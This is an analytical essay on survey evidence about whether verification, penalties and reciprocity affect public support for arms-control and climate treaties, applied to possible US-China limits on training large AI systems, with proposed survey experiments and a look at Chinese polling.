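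Kohut himself said that verification was extremely important to the public. He supported this with two more figures: close to 70% favoured a mutual, verifiable freeze, and 60% did not trust the Soviets to keep their side of the bargain. His conclusion is plausible, but neither figure proves it. To show that verification mattered, Gallup would have needed to ask about a freeze without it. The nearest comparison is with the CBS and Times poll, where support was 72% for a freeze that The Christian Science Monitor described without mentioning any checks. Adding "verifiable" to the question may have made little difference because people already assumed that a serious treaty would include checks. (Two separate polls are weak evidence for this, since their wording and timing also differed.)

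A Gallup poll from May 1983 is more informative because it also asked whether verification was likely to happen. The National Association of Evangelicals commissioned it, and Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in person. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports these results:

| Question | Evangelicals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Favour an immediate, verifiable US-Soviet freeze | 60% | 75% |
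| Oppose it | 18% | 16% |
| No opinion | 22% | 9% |

About three in four people, evangelical or not, did not believe that the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection of their nuclear weapons. Evangelicals made up 17% of the sample, so support for a verifiable freeze across the whole public was about 72%. If these figures are right, at least 47% of the public favoured a verifiable freeze while doubting that the Soviets would allow the inspections it needed.

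Jim Bell, a consultant who analysed the poll, thought that evangelicals treated the freeze question as hypothetical. He believed they would have welcomed a freeze with inspections but didn't expect one. This seems right and probably applies to other respondents too, so the 72% is a poor forecast of support for any freeze the two governments were likely to sign. The same poll found 22% support for a unilateral freeze, 50 points lower. But that version removed the Soviet promise as well as the means of checking it, so the difference doesn't show how much inspections alone affected support.

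Campaigners had good reason to keep verification in the proposal. California's ballot measure called for a halt that both sides could check and verify, and an actor in a television advertisement for it promised to "check on the Russians or there won't be a deal." Opponents could not easily object to verification in principle, so they argued that it wasn't feasible. The Heritage Foundation called verification of a freeze "highly difficult, if not impossible". Rousselot told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he would favour a freeze with true equality and proper monitoring, although he had voted against the freeze resolution in Congress. A voter who shared his view could still have answered yes to Gallup's question.

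Graham's review of public opinion on arms control suggests why this mattered. He found that support of 70% to 79% usually made the political system act and deterred opponents, while support below 50% rarely influenced decision-makers. Support for the freeze fell in either range, depending on the question. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for a substitute resolution that reflected the Reagan administration's position. Perhaps some members felt safe voting against a 70% majority because they could dispute the conditions it depended on.

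According to the Arms Control Association, respondents in another nuclear poll read a description of a "verifiable agreement" to reduce the number of nuclear weapons on high alert, then the objection that it would be too difficult to make sure other countries did not cheat. Even so, 82% wanted the US to work with other nuclear powers on such reductions, and 16% did not. Because respondents were told the agreement was verifiable, the poll doesn't show how many people would accept one they believed nobody could check.

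### The Iran agreement of 2026

In June 2026 the US negotiated a deal with Iran to end the war between them. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,679 American adult citizens about four of its terms and about the deal as a whole:

| What respondents judged | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US lifts oil sanctions and unfreezes Iranian assets | 41% | 27% | 33% |
| The Strait of Hormuz reopens, toll-free for 60 days | 69% | 6% | 24% |
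| Iran promises not to develop nuclear weapons, and the two countries negotiate over its enriched uranium | 69% | 8% | 23% |
| The US and its partners plan $300 billion for reconstruction | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| The deal overall | 32% | 24% | 44% |

None of the four terms mentions inspection. The nuclear term consists only of a promise and further negotiations, yet 69% supported it. In the same survey, 67% expected Iran to try to develop nuclear weapons in the future, so at least 36% of respondents supported the term and expected Iran to pursue the weapons anyway.

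Someone who expects Iran to break a promise can still prefer having it, because the US gives up nothing in return. The US would have given something up under the terms on sanctions and reconstruction, which were much less popular. Support for the nuclear term therefore doesn't show that people would support a limit without verification, or even honesty. A binding AI limit would be a harder test, because Americans would have to give something up in return for a promise they might not believe. The nuclear term also combines a promise with a negotiation, and respondents could have liked either one.

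People may have assumed that the deal included inspections. The 2015 agreement had the fourth-highest verification score of the 31 in Wan and colleagues' study, and respondents who remembered its inspectors could have expected them to return.

YouGov randomised the question order, so about half the respondents judged the four terms first and the rest began with the deal overall. This was useful because reading about a $300 billion reconstruction plan could easily change someone's opinion of the whole agreement. Comparing the two halves' overall answers would show the effect of reading the terms first. But the overall figures in the table combine both halves, and even separate figures would measure only the combined effect of all four terms.

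YouGov could have tested whether verification affects support by telling a random half of the sample that international inspectors would have access to Iran's nuclear sites. An effect would most likely show up in the question about the deal overall, where 44% were undecided. The nuclear term was already so popular that it had few opponents left to persuade.

### A working check and an honest rival

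A person's answer to a verification question depends on at least two beliefs: whether the rival would try to cheat, and whether the inspectors would catch it. Let *c* be the chance that the rival tries to break the limit, and *d* the chance that inspectors catch the attempt in time. The chance of a successful violation is then

*c* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose one American thinks China is 80% likely to cheat and another puts the chance at 10%. They would see these risks of a successful violation:

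| Belief about China | Inspectors catch 1 violation in 10 | Inspectors catch 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% likely to cheat | 72% | 8% |
| 10% likely to cheat | 9% | 1% |

If both people would accept a risk of up to 10%, the trusting one supports the treaty with either kind of inspection, while the distrustful one supports it only with the better kind. The distrustful person faces about the same risk with good inspectors (8%) as the trusting person does with bad ones (9%), so they could both support the treaty despite having very different opinions about China.

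Better checks should therefore raise support most among people who distrust the rival. If support rises just as much among people who trust the rival, they may value inspections for another reason, such as a belief that any serious treaty should have them. If support doesn't rise among distrustful people, they may not believe the stated odds. Kohut's 60% who did not trust the Soviets could have included many people who would doubt such odds, but they can't be identified from a question about trust alone.

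The two beliefs also affect each other. A rival that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat, at least if getting caught has consequences. And people may take a government's willingness to admit inspectors as a sign of good faith. If support rises when a pollster adds "China has agreed to surprise inspections" to the description of a treaty, respondents may have become more confident in the inspectors, or they may have decided that a country with something to hide would have refused.

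A pollster can partly avoid this problem by asking about verification methods that don't need China's permission. If better satellites and customs data raise the chance of catching a violation, China has conceded nothing, so respondents learn nothing new about its intentions. They may still think that China would be less tempted to cheat, so the survey should measure that belief too.

### An experiment for AI limits

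The AI surveys described earlier do not isolate the effect of verification on support. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary whether compliance was inspected, and the Morning Consult question did not mention inspections. RAND asked about monitoring the technology, not about checking whether a foreign government keeps its promises.

A split-sample experiment could measure the effect directly. Everyone would read the same opening:

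"Suppose the United States and China both sign a treaty that bans training AI systems above a set size. A country caught breaking the ban would face trade sanctions. Each country would use satellites, electricity data and records of chip sales to look for secret training in the other."

The survey would then randomly assign each person to one of five versions:

| Version | What the respondent reads next |
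|---|---|
| No odds | Nothing further |
| Weak check | "Suppose these methods would catch about 1 in 10 violations before the forbidden system was finished." |
| Moderate check | The same sentence, with "5 in 10" |
| Strong check | The same sentence, with "9 in 10" |
| Strong check with visits | "Inspectors from each country would also visit large data centres in the other. Suppose that together these methods would catch about 9 in 10 violations before the forbidden system was finished." |

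Everyone would answer, "Would you support or oppose the United States taking part in this treaty?", with "not sure" as an option. China accepts the ban in every version and the penalty never changes, so the difference in support between the weak and strong checks measures the effect of the detection odds. The deadline also stays the same, so that people don't take higher odds to mean earlier detection. With 1,000 people in each group, the smallest difference the survey could reliably detect between two versions would be about 6 percentage points, or 8 after weighting like that in the Annenberg poll.

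Two follow-up questions would check how people understood the treaty: "How likely is it that China would try to break the ban?" and "If it did, how likely is it that the United States would find out in time?" Answers to the second question should rise with the stated odds of detection. If they don't, respondents ignored or disbelieved the figures, and a flat level of support would not show whether they care about verification. If the stated odds also changed answers to the first question, they may have affected support partly by making people more confident that China would comply.

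Suppose that support is 52% with the weak check, 60% with the moderate one and 70% with the strong one. A small majority would then accept even poor verification, but at least 18% of people would support the treaty only if the check were better than weak. If support were instead 40%, 42% and 65%, most of the increase would come between the moderate and strong checks. That would be a problem for negotiators, because existing methods may not provide such high odds. Support in the version without odds would suggest what people assume about verification when it is left out of an ordinary poll.

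The version with visits has the same odds as the strong check, but it adds the main drawback of inspection by letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Lower support for this version would suggest that people object to the intrusion. The treaty might then get more support with independent inspectors, which a further version could test. Similar support for the two versions would be harder to interpret, because people might not mind the visits, or the reassurance of seeing China open its own data centres might offset their objections. The follow-up question about China's intentions would help distinguish between these explanations.

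## Does support depend on penalties for violators?

People tend to prefer a treaty that includes some penalty for cheating, but the penalty matters less to them than what the treaty costs and how many countries join. In the most detailed experiment, a large penalty made a treaty less popular than no penalty. Nearly all of this evidence concerns penalties written into a treaty, and researchers know much less about whether people would pay to impose one.

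### Who punishes whom, and at whose cost

If a pollster asks "Would you support the treaty if countries that broke it faced penalties?", respondents have to imagine the penalty, and one could picture a visa ban while another pictures the sabotage of a data centre. Serious proposals contain penalties that differ this much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and its enforcement measures include export controls on AI chips and on the inputs for making them, economic sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disrupting a violator's AI project.

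A usable question has to settle four things:

| Choice | One possible wording | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who punishes | "The United States would impose the penalty." | "An international council would impose the penalty." |
| How hard | "The violator would receive a public warning." | "The violator could no longer buy advanced AI chips." |
| At whose cost | "The penalty would not affect prices in the United States." | "The penalty would cost the average American household $20 a month." |
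| Who can be punished | "Any other country that breaks the limit would face the penalty." | "Any country that breaks the limit, including the United States, would face the penalty." |

A penalty's credibility depends partly on who imposes it. An Executive Council, with the US and China as its first members, would govern the treaty that Scher and Abecassis helped draft. The two countries could put a lot of pressure on a third, but the council would presumably struggle to punish either of them.

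The severity of a penalty depends partly on its type. Sanctions make cheating more expensive, whereas disrupting a project can deny the violator what it hoped to gain. Denying that gain should matter most to people who fear losing the lead in AI.

Penalties also tend to hurt the countries that impose them. Export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, and trade sanctions raise prices for American households. A survey question that omits these costs measures support for a penalty with no economic downside for the respondent's country.

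### When one's own country could be punished

A penalty on other countries is attractive because it makes them less likely to cheat. If the penalty could also fall on the respondent's own country, the respondent has to weigh that benefit against the chance of paying. Let *S* be the size of the penalty, *R*(*S*) the value a person places on the extra compliance it produces abroad, and *q* the chance that the person's own country has to pay it. To that person, the penalty clause is worth

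*R*(*S*) − *qS*

The expected cost, *qS*, grows in proportion to the penalty. The benefit probably grows more slowly, because a penalty that already deters most cheats has little left to add. Here is an example with invented numbers for a person who sees a one in four chance that their own country will have to pay:

| Penalty, per household per month | Value of deterring others | Expected cost at home | Net value |
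|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $5 | $2.75 | +$2.25 |
| $32 | $8 | $8 | $0 |
| $43 | $9 | $10.75 | −$1.75 |

This person favors the small penalty, is indifferent between the middle one and no penalty, and opposes the large one. If the respondent's own country were exempt, *q* would be zero and the respondent would prefer the largest penalty. A pollster can easily write a question with that exemption, but China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that exempted the United States.

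The chance *q* covers deliberate cheating by one's own government, an American company breaking the limit in secret, and a hostile council finding a violation where there was none. Some people will also object to any foreign authority over their country, however unlikely a penalty is. But a possible penalty on the US could increase support among people who distrust American AI companies, since it gives the US government a reason to control those companies.

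A study of the United Nations offers some indirect evidence. People in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the US chose between UN designs that varied in features such as how binding resolutions would be and what powers the UN would have to enforce them, according to WFM Canada's *International Survey*. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera report in *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* that proposals for weaker international authority were less appealing, even though the sample included some of the world's most powerful countries. However, *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022) found that people's preferences depended on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. For example, an American might accept a strong enforcement body with a US veto but reject the same body without one.

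The European Union can already punish its members, and its citizens disagree more about sanctioning powers than about most other parts of its design. In one survey of 13 member states, many people in Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark and Sweden preferred national courts to the EU's Court of Justice.

A pollster could test how penalties affect support by describing three versions of the same AI treaty: one without penalties, one with trade sanctions on any other country that breaks the limit, and one with trade sanctions on any country that breaks it, including the US. If support rose in the second version and fell back in the third, people would want penalties for other countries but not for their own. The pollster should also ask how likely the US is to break the limit. If fear of sanctions on the US explains the fall, it should be largest among people who think a US violation is likely.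 If support fell just as much among people who are sure the US would comply, that would suggest they object to foreign authority.

### Small and large sanctions in a climate treaty

The fullest test of penalties comes from climate policy. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) reports a conjoint experiment that YouGov ran in summer 2012 with 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and the UK and 2,500 in the US. (Bechtel and Scheve published the study in 2013 as *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*.) Each person saw four pairs of treaties, chose one from each pair, and rated every treaty from 1 to 10 by how likely they would be to vote for it in a referendum.

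| Feature | Options | Effect on the chance that people chose the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost to the average household | Five levels, from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP ($53 to $267 in the US) | −10 points at 1% of GDP and −25 to −30 at 2%, compared with 0.5% |
| Cost sharing | Only rich countries pay; in proportion to current emissions; in proportion to past emissions; rich countries pay more than poor ones | Roughly +5 to +7 points for each of the others, compared with only rich countries paying |
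| Countries taking part | 20, 80 or 160 out of 192 | +9 points for 80 and +15 for 160, compared with 20 |
| Share of emissions covered | 40%, 60% or 80% | About +5 points for 80%, compared with 40% |
| Monitoring | Own government, independent commission, United Nations or Greenpeace | About +6 points for an independent commission, compared with own government |
| Sanction for missing targets | None, low, medium or high ($11, $32 or $43 a month per household in the US) | About +3 points for low, −2 for medium and −5 for high, compared with none |

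Cost had by far the largest effect, followed by the number of countries. (Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, a summary from Stanford University, gives a larger effect of about 15 points for going from 20 countries to 80.)

The number of countries seems to matter partly because of reciprocity. Before evaluating the treaties, respondents played a game in which they could give away part of a gift card, and the researchers recorded how much each person's gift depended on the other player's. People who matched their partners more closely were almost twice as sensitive to how many countries joined a treaty. Effectiveness also mattered. Going from 20 countries to 160 raised support by 20 points among people who supported climate cooperation in general, but by only 9 among everyone else.

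The results for sanctions differ between countries. Bechtel and Scheve express them as the extra monthly cost that people would accept in return for each feature. Multiplying those amounts by the effect of cost on support gives these approximate effects in percentage points:

| Sanction, compared with none | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +5 | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Medium | +1 | +1 | −5 | −4 |
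| High | −3 | −2 | −7 | −9 |

Only French and German respondents clearly preferred a low sanction to none. The gains in the UK and the US were small and not statistically significant. High sanctions made the treaty less attractive in all four countries.

The results seem to follow the pattern in the invented example, perhaps because of the experiment's wording. Bechtel and Scheve stated each sanction as a monthly amount for the average household, in the respondent's own currency, so an American who read "$43 per month" probably thought of an American household paying it. An ordinary extra cost of $43 a month would have reduced American support by about 7 points, and the high sanction reduced it by about 9. Americans therefore disliked a penalty they might never have to pay at least as much as a certain cost of the same size. Some may have added the sanction to the cost of the treaty without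 noticing that it applied only if the country missed its targets.

The drop in support for high sanctions is weak evidence that people object to punishing other countries severely, and better evidence that they object to severe penalties they might face themselves. The experiment can't separate the two reactions because every sanction applied to all members.

People who already supported climate cooperation were more tolerant of penalties. A low sanction raised their support by about 4 points, and a medium one made no difference. Among everyone else, a medium sanction lowered support by about 7 points. Bechtel and Scheve take this as a sign that people value sanctions for making a treaty more effective. That is plausible, though people who care more about the climate may just be more willing to pay.

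Even the high sanctions were too small to deter a government that considered only money. Bechtel and Scheve set them at 5%, 15% and 20% of what a household would pay under a treaty costing 2% of GDP. In the US, a government that ignored such a treaty could save households $213 a month and expose them to a penalty of at most $43. People most preferred the 5% sanction, which was $11 a month.

Cheating on AI limits could bring a military advantage worth far more than any fine. A penalty large enough to deter China might be more than Americans would accept for themselves. But if the situation is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman believe, a small penalty would be enough.

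Penalties might also be more popular for AI than for climate because violations are more likely to be deliberate. A country can miss an emissions target because of a cold winter or an economic boom, but it can hardly train a huge AI system by accident. People may therefore feel that a country that breaks an AI limit deserves punishment more, and they may also think their own country is less likely to be punished.

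According to Jordan, better treaty design turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in France, Germany and the UK and raised American support from 29% to 47%. Penalties contributed little to these gains. Bechtel and Scheve compared a treaty resembling the climate negotiations of the time, which cost 2% of GDP and had no sanctions, with a more popular design that cost 0.5% and had a low sanction. For Americans, the changes add up to about 45 points in the choice rate, by the same conversion as above. Lower costs account for 27 of those points, fairer cost sharing for 9, better monitoring for 5, broader coverage of emissions for 2 and the low sanction for 1.

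### Enforcement in an AI agreement

The largest experiment on AI agreements also varied enforcement. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. The polling firm Respondi matched the samples to each country's population on social characteristics and region. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for international AI governance, chose one from each pair and rated their support for both. The proposals varied in four features:

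| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 |
| Who leads the drafting | The UN, the EU, the US, China, or India and Brazil together |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Subject | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general |

The source is a slide deck that describes the main results in words, and the researchers do not appear to have published exact estimates since. Broad participation had the strongest appeal, people in all six countries preferred that the UN lead the drafting, and respondents showed "strong support for some enforcement mechanisms" compared with none. Proposals to protect user data drew more support than those on other subjects. This surprised the researchers, because respondents named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main worries. The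 researchers suggest that people may expect international rules to work better for privacy.

The preference for enforcement is unlikely to be due to chance. Each person seems to have judged three pairs of proposals, so each level of enforcement appeared in about 68,000 proposals. The standard error of the difference between two levels is therefore about 0.3 points. In a single country, with about 7,500 respondents, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points.

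The slides also chart the results for each country but don't give the numbers. The charts' scales run from about 40% to 55%, so no single feature seems to have made a proposal overwhelmingly popular or unpopular anywhere. The scales for Germany and Japan extend lower than the others, which suggests that at least one feature was particularly disliked there. Without the numbers, readers can't tell whether Americans and Chinese people differ on global enforcement, although Gallego and colleagues had expected that some publics might be reluctant to give up sovereignty.

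The enforcement options specify only the first of the four choices, who punishes. "Global enforcement" could mean a fine or a trade embargo, and respondents were not told what it would cost or whether their own country could be a target. Domestic enforcement presumably means that each government polices its own companies. A violation in China would then go unpunished unless the Chinese government acted. Someone who prefers domestic enforcement to none may want legally binding rules at home without wanting to punish other countries.

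None of the subjects is a ban on training powerful AI systems. Someone might support penalties for misusing personal data because they expect other people's companies to pay them. The number of participating countries also doesn't determine whether a rival has joined, since either China or the US could still stay out if 160 of 195 countries took part.

In both the climate and AI experiments, broad participation appealed strongly to respondents, and at least some enforcement drew more support than none. Neither result shows that people would reject an agreement without penalties, and the AI proposals did not specify a cost. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, tested arguments about AI rules in the same six countries in 2024 and found that, on most subjects, mentioning the costs of regulation lowered support more than any other argument. Global enforcement might well have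 appealed less if the AI proposals had attached a cost to it.

### Two proposals that differ only in enforcement

Suppose 120 countries are considering a UN-drafted agreement on autonomous weapons. Proposal A has no enforcement and Proposal B has global enforcement. The real estimates are not public, so suppose also that people in the AI conjoint chose proposals without enforcement 46% of the time and those with global enforcement 53% of the time.

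The effect of global enforcement is then 7 points. If people had to choose between A and B, about 57% would choose B. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the estimate comes from pairs in which other features usually differed too.

A campaigner might want to conclude that B would win a referendum, or that A would lose one. The 57% supports neither claim. Here are three populations of 100 people that would all produce it:

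| | First population | Second population | Third population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for A | 80 | 43 | 20 |
| Would vote for B | 80 | 57 | 20 |
| Would choose B over A | 57 | 57 | 57 |

In the first population, either proposal would pass easily, and adding enforcement might not change any votes. In the second, enforcement raises support from a minority to a majority. In the third, both proposals fail, and most people just consider B less bad. Only the second population would give a government a strong reason to insist on penalties.

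The ratings could distinguish between these populations if the researchers published them separately for each level of enforcement. The slides report only considerable overall support for global AI governance, somewhat higher among young and highly educated people.

The estimate also doesn't show how support would change if negotiators replaced "global enforcement" with a specific penalty. Suppose they agreed that any violator would lose access to advanced chips. Some people who had imagined a mild penalty would find this too harsh, and others would realise that it could apply to their own country. B could lose its 7-point advantage even if nobody changed their mind about enforcement in principle.

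### Paying for a penalty

People who want a treaty to have teeth may feel differently when the bill arrives. Kiratli (2025), in *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion*, studied reactions to penalties that a government was about to impose. In December 2024, 1,502 Americans each read about five imaginary allies that had acted against US interests. An ally might have spent too little on defence, refused to send troops, bought Russian and Chinese weapons, blocked a new member of the alliance or broken US sanctions against a third country. The respondents then read what the US government planned to do and rated the plan from 0 to 10:

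| Planned response | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 4.8 |
| Break the alliance | 5.8 |
| Denounce the ally publicly | 6.0 |
| Impose economic measures | 6.2 |
| Reduce military support | 6.4 |

Americans preferred each of the four punishments to doing nothing, and they liked the two intermediate ones best. This ranking makes sense if people want a penalty that hurts the offender but preserves a useful relationship.

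The most popular penalty, however, was reducing military support, which saves the US money. Economic measures can raise prices at home, but the experiment described them as "trade restrictions or financial penalties" without mentioning this. It therefore shows support for punishment when it appears to be free. Each respondent also judged a plan the government had already made, and some may have approved because the government seemed decisive.

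The ally's political system also mattered. Approval of economic measures was 0.3 points higher for authoritarian allies than for democratic ones, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Approval of doing nothing was 0.5 points lower. The preference for economic measures over inaction was therefore about 0.85 points larger. The ally's military strength made no significant difference.

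These findings apply most directly to a friendly country that breaks an AI treaty, for example by hosting a forbidden data centre. Americans would probably support some pressure on it, though less if it were a democracy. The findings don't imply that Americans would be even keener to punish China, because the US gives China no military aid to withdraw, and trade sanctions on China would clearly cost Americans money too.

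Tingley and Tomz found that support for cutting off trade rose 14 points when a polluter had broken a treaty, while Kiratli found that a formal alliance treaty did not change how willing Americans were to punish an ally. The two results are compatible because the climate treaty contained the promise that the country broke, whereas an ally that, say, bought Russian weapons had not necessarily violated the alliance treaty. People may care whether a country has broken its word but care little whether the relationship is formal.

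Experiments on the laws of war suggest that a breach of international law affects people's willingness to send economic aid more than their willingness to use force. In France, the UK and the US, people who read that a foreign army or rebel group obeyed those laws approved of it more than people who read that it did not, and in most cases were more willing to send it economic aid. Support for military intervention stayed fairly low even for combatants who had obeyed the laws. These experiments measured help for one side in a foreign war, which isn't the same as punishing the other side. If the same pattern holds for punishment, it would be a problem for a treaty that relied on physically disrupting a violator's AI project. Hardly any of Tingley and Tomz's respondents wanted military action against a polluter, although a country close to building a dangerous AI system might alarm them more.

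*US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026) is a plan for a study of how much of the cost of economically coercing another country Americans would accept. It is a registered report, which means the design is published before there are results, and none are available yet. The researchers intend to give people a constrained choice about how much of that cost to accept. The target is either China or Canada, and the policy is called either sanctions or tariffs.

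Comparing China with Canada could show whether Americans would pay more to put pressure on a rival than on an ally. The labels "tariff" and "sanction" matter because a voter may see a tariff as protection for American industry and a sanction as punishment for bad behaviour, even if both raise prices by the same amount. But the published plan does not mention AI or a broken treaty. To apply the method to an AI limit, researchers would have to tell people that China had broken a specific promise, name a monthly cost for the average household, and ask whether the US should still impose the penalty.

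## How do the answers differ in China and other countries?

A binding AI limit between the United States and China needs consent in both countries, and terms that reassure one public may put off the other. Americans may want inspectors in Chinese data centres, and Chinese people may want them in American ones, while both dislike the idea of foreign inspectors at home. Here is an invented example:

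| Who inspects the data centres | American support | Chinese support |
|---|---|---|
| Each country inspects its own | 42% | 68% |
| Americans inspect China's, but not the reverse | 70% | 15% |
| Each country inspects the other's | 61% | 46% |
| Inspectors from neutral countries visit both | 56% | 55% |

In a poll of Americans alone, one-way inspections would come out ahead, but the Chinese government would reject them. Neutral inspectors are the only option with majority support in both countries, although they are neither public's first choice.

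Chinese voters can't remove their government, so their opinions influence policy less directly, but they still seem to matter. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) notes that the Chinese government asked for public input in 2018 on how to respond to US tariff threats, and later justified its retaliation by saying the public supported it. *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?* (Bernauer, Dong and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that Chinese leaders respond to public demands on the environment, though it accepts that the government may also shape what people think. A Chinese poll is probably better evidence of what the government could do without much resistance than of what public opinion would force it to do.

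### Asking about AI limits in China

Online surveys in China tend to miss older and less educated people. Bernauer and colleagues recruited 1,067 people through the social networks WeChat and Sina Weibo. About 60% were in their twenties, compared with about 9% of the population, and roughly 90% were at university or had a degree. Lundgren and Tallberg's commercial panel was more balanced, with quotas and weights for age, gender and education. However, weighting can't add people who never join online panels.

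An unusual sample can still show whether a condition changes support among the people in it, but other people might react differently. To check for this, Steinberg and Tan tested whether age, income or education changed how people responded to their experiments. One of 21 tests was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce. They also excluded anyone who finished the survey in under five minutes.

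Respondents' caution about criticising the government is a harder problem. Researchers measure it with list experiments. Half the respondents see, for example, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the Communist Party. If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 2.2, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but no one has had to reveal their own view of it. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that support for the Party exceeds 90% when researchers ask directly, but is between 50% and 70% in list experiments. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* puts the gap at 16 to 22 points and finds it largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Young, urban people are easy to reach online, so a panel that overrepresents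 them may have more self-censorship than the country as a whole.

List experiments are much less precise than direct questions. If the number of statements people accept has a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, four times that of a direct question. It would need about 16,000 people to match the direct question's precision.

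A split sample can avoid some of the problem. If caution adds 15 points to support in both groups, the difference between them is still correct. But the difference is misleading if the condition changes which answer feels safe. If one group reads that the Chinese government has accepted an AI treaty and the other reads that it has refused, people in the first group would criticize the government by opposing the treaty, and people in the second by supporting it. To test reciprocity, a pollster should therefore keep Beijing's position the same in every version and vary only what Washington does.

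Even factual questions can be sensitive. After Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer showed people figures on coal use, a majority of the Chinese respondents failed to report that China's use had risen. The researchers suspected that the political climate was the reason, although some respondents may have been looking at a small dip in 2011–2012.

In climate negotiations, the Chinese government long opposed legally binding targets for developing countries, among which it counted China. Some Chinese respondents may therefore hear "a binding international limit" as an attempt by richer countries to hold China back. But ordinary people don't necessarily share their government's objection. In Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's conjoint experiment, the legal status of a climate agreement mattered more to Chinese respondents than to Americans. A pollster could avoid the words "binding" and "international" by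 describing the arrangement: "China and the United States would each pass a law banning the training of AI systems above a set size."

### National or international rules for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of December 2025 provides the best comparison of what different publics want from AI rules, with at least 2,000 respondents in each of seven countries. The table shows which option people in each country tended to choose:

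| Country | Aim | Who makes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| UK | Safety | Government | International |
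| US | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

In the seven countries combined, people chose proposals for international rules about 3 percentage points more often than proposals for national ones. China and the US, the two countries whose agreement matters most for limits on advanced AI, are the exceptions. Americans judged about 36,000 proposals, which should be enough to detect an average preference of a few points, so the American result is unlikely to be due to a small sample. But an average near zero can conceal two large groups with opposite views. In the seven countries combined, people who favoured international cooperation even if it meant giving up some sovereignty preferred international rules, while people who didn't had almost no preference.

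Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI, the area where people in most other countries most wanted international rules. This could mean that Chinese support for a treaty on military AI would be weak, but someone can prefer national rules without rejecting a treaty. A Chinese respondent may want Chinese officials, not foreign ones, to regulate Chinese companies, and still want the US to adopt the same limit. Most arms control treaties also work partly through national laws. The survey can't show whether such a respondent would support a reciprocal limit, because it did not vary whether rivals complied, whether anyone checked, or whether violators faced a penalty.

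Chinese respondents were also open to some international designs. Lundgren and Tallberg used their results to predict how often people would choose each combination of features. Chinese respondents favoured national government rules most strongly, but international government rules aimed at safety also did fairly well with them, as they did with Americans and Europeans. In the six-country AI conjoint, Chinese respondents also preferred the UN to lead the drafting, though all the proposals were international, so nobody could choose national rules.

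China had the largest preference for government over company rules, but caution about criticising the government might have inflated it, since choosing the government is also the safe answer. Caution may have had less effect on the choice between national and international rules, which is less obviously a test of loyalty. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute mainly to differences in how people use rating scales. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.6 out of 7 in China and 5.4 in the US, but this is therefore poor evidence that Chinese people want regulation more.

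### A pause that everyone accepts

Reciprocity can only persuade people who see some reason for a limit. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 whether they would support pausing the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months. About 35% agreed and 43% disagreed. A worldwide pause is reciprocal, so most of those who disagreed were probably not worried about China pausing alone, though some may have doubted that other countries would comply.

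The students may have seen little danger. About 80% of them thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. American polls from 2023 found majorities for a pause, but those polls covered the general public, and students at two elite universities are an unusual group.

However, about 85% of the same students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the US. Corvino and Li point out that both answers match the government's own position. The students answered anonymously but had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made some of them careful.

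Corvino and Li also cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, in which 91% of Chinese respondents supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large AI models used in social services. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. As in the US, rules seem much more popular than stopping development. These Chinese answers all date from well before the Washington and Shenzhen summits of autumn 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

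### Two climate experiments that seem to disagree

In *Effect of reciprocity on public opinion of international climate treaties*, Stroik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) asked college students and other adults in the US and China whether their own country should sign a treaty with commitments to cut emissions. Some respondents read that the other country would sign, some that it would not, and some read nothing about the other country's decision. This design is almost exactly the three-version test that nobody seems to have run on AI limits in the US.

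Learning that the other country would not sign lowered support in both countries, among students and older adults alike. Learning that it would sign raised support among American adults but made no noticeable difference to American students. Chinese support did not rise and may have fallen slightly, though that change was not statistically significant.

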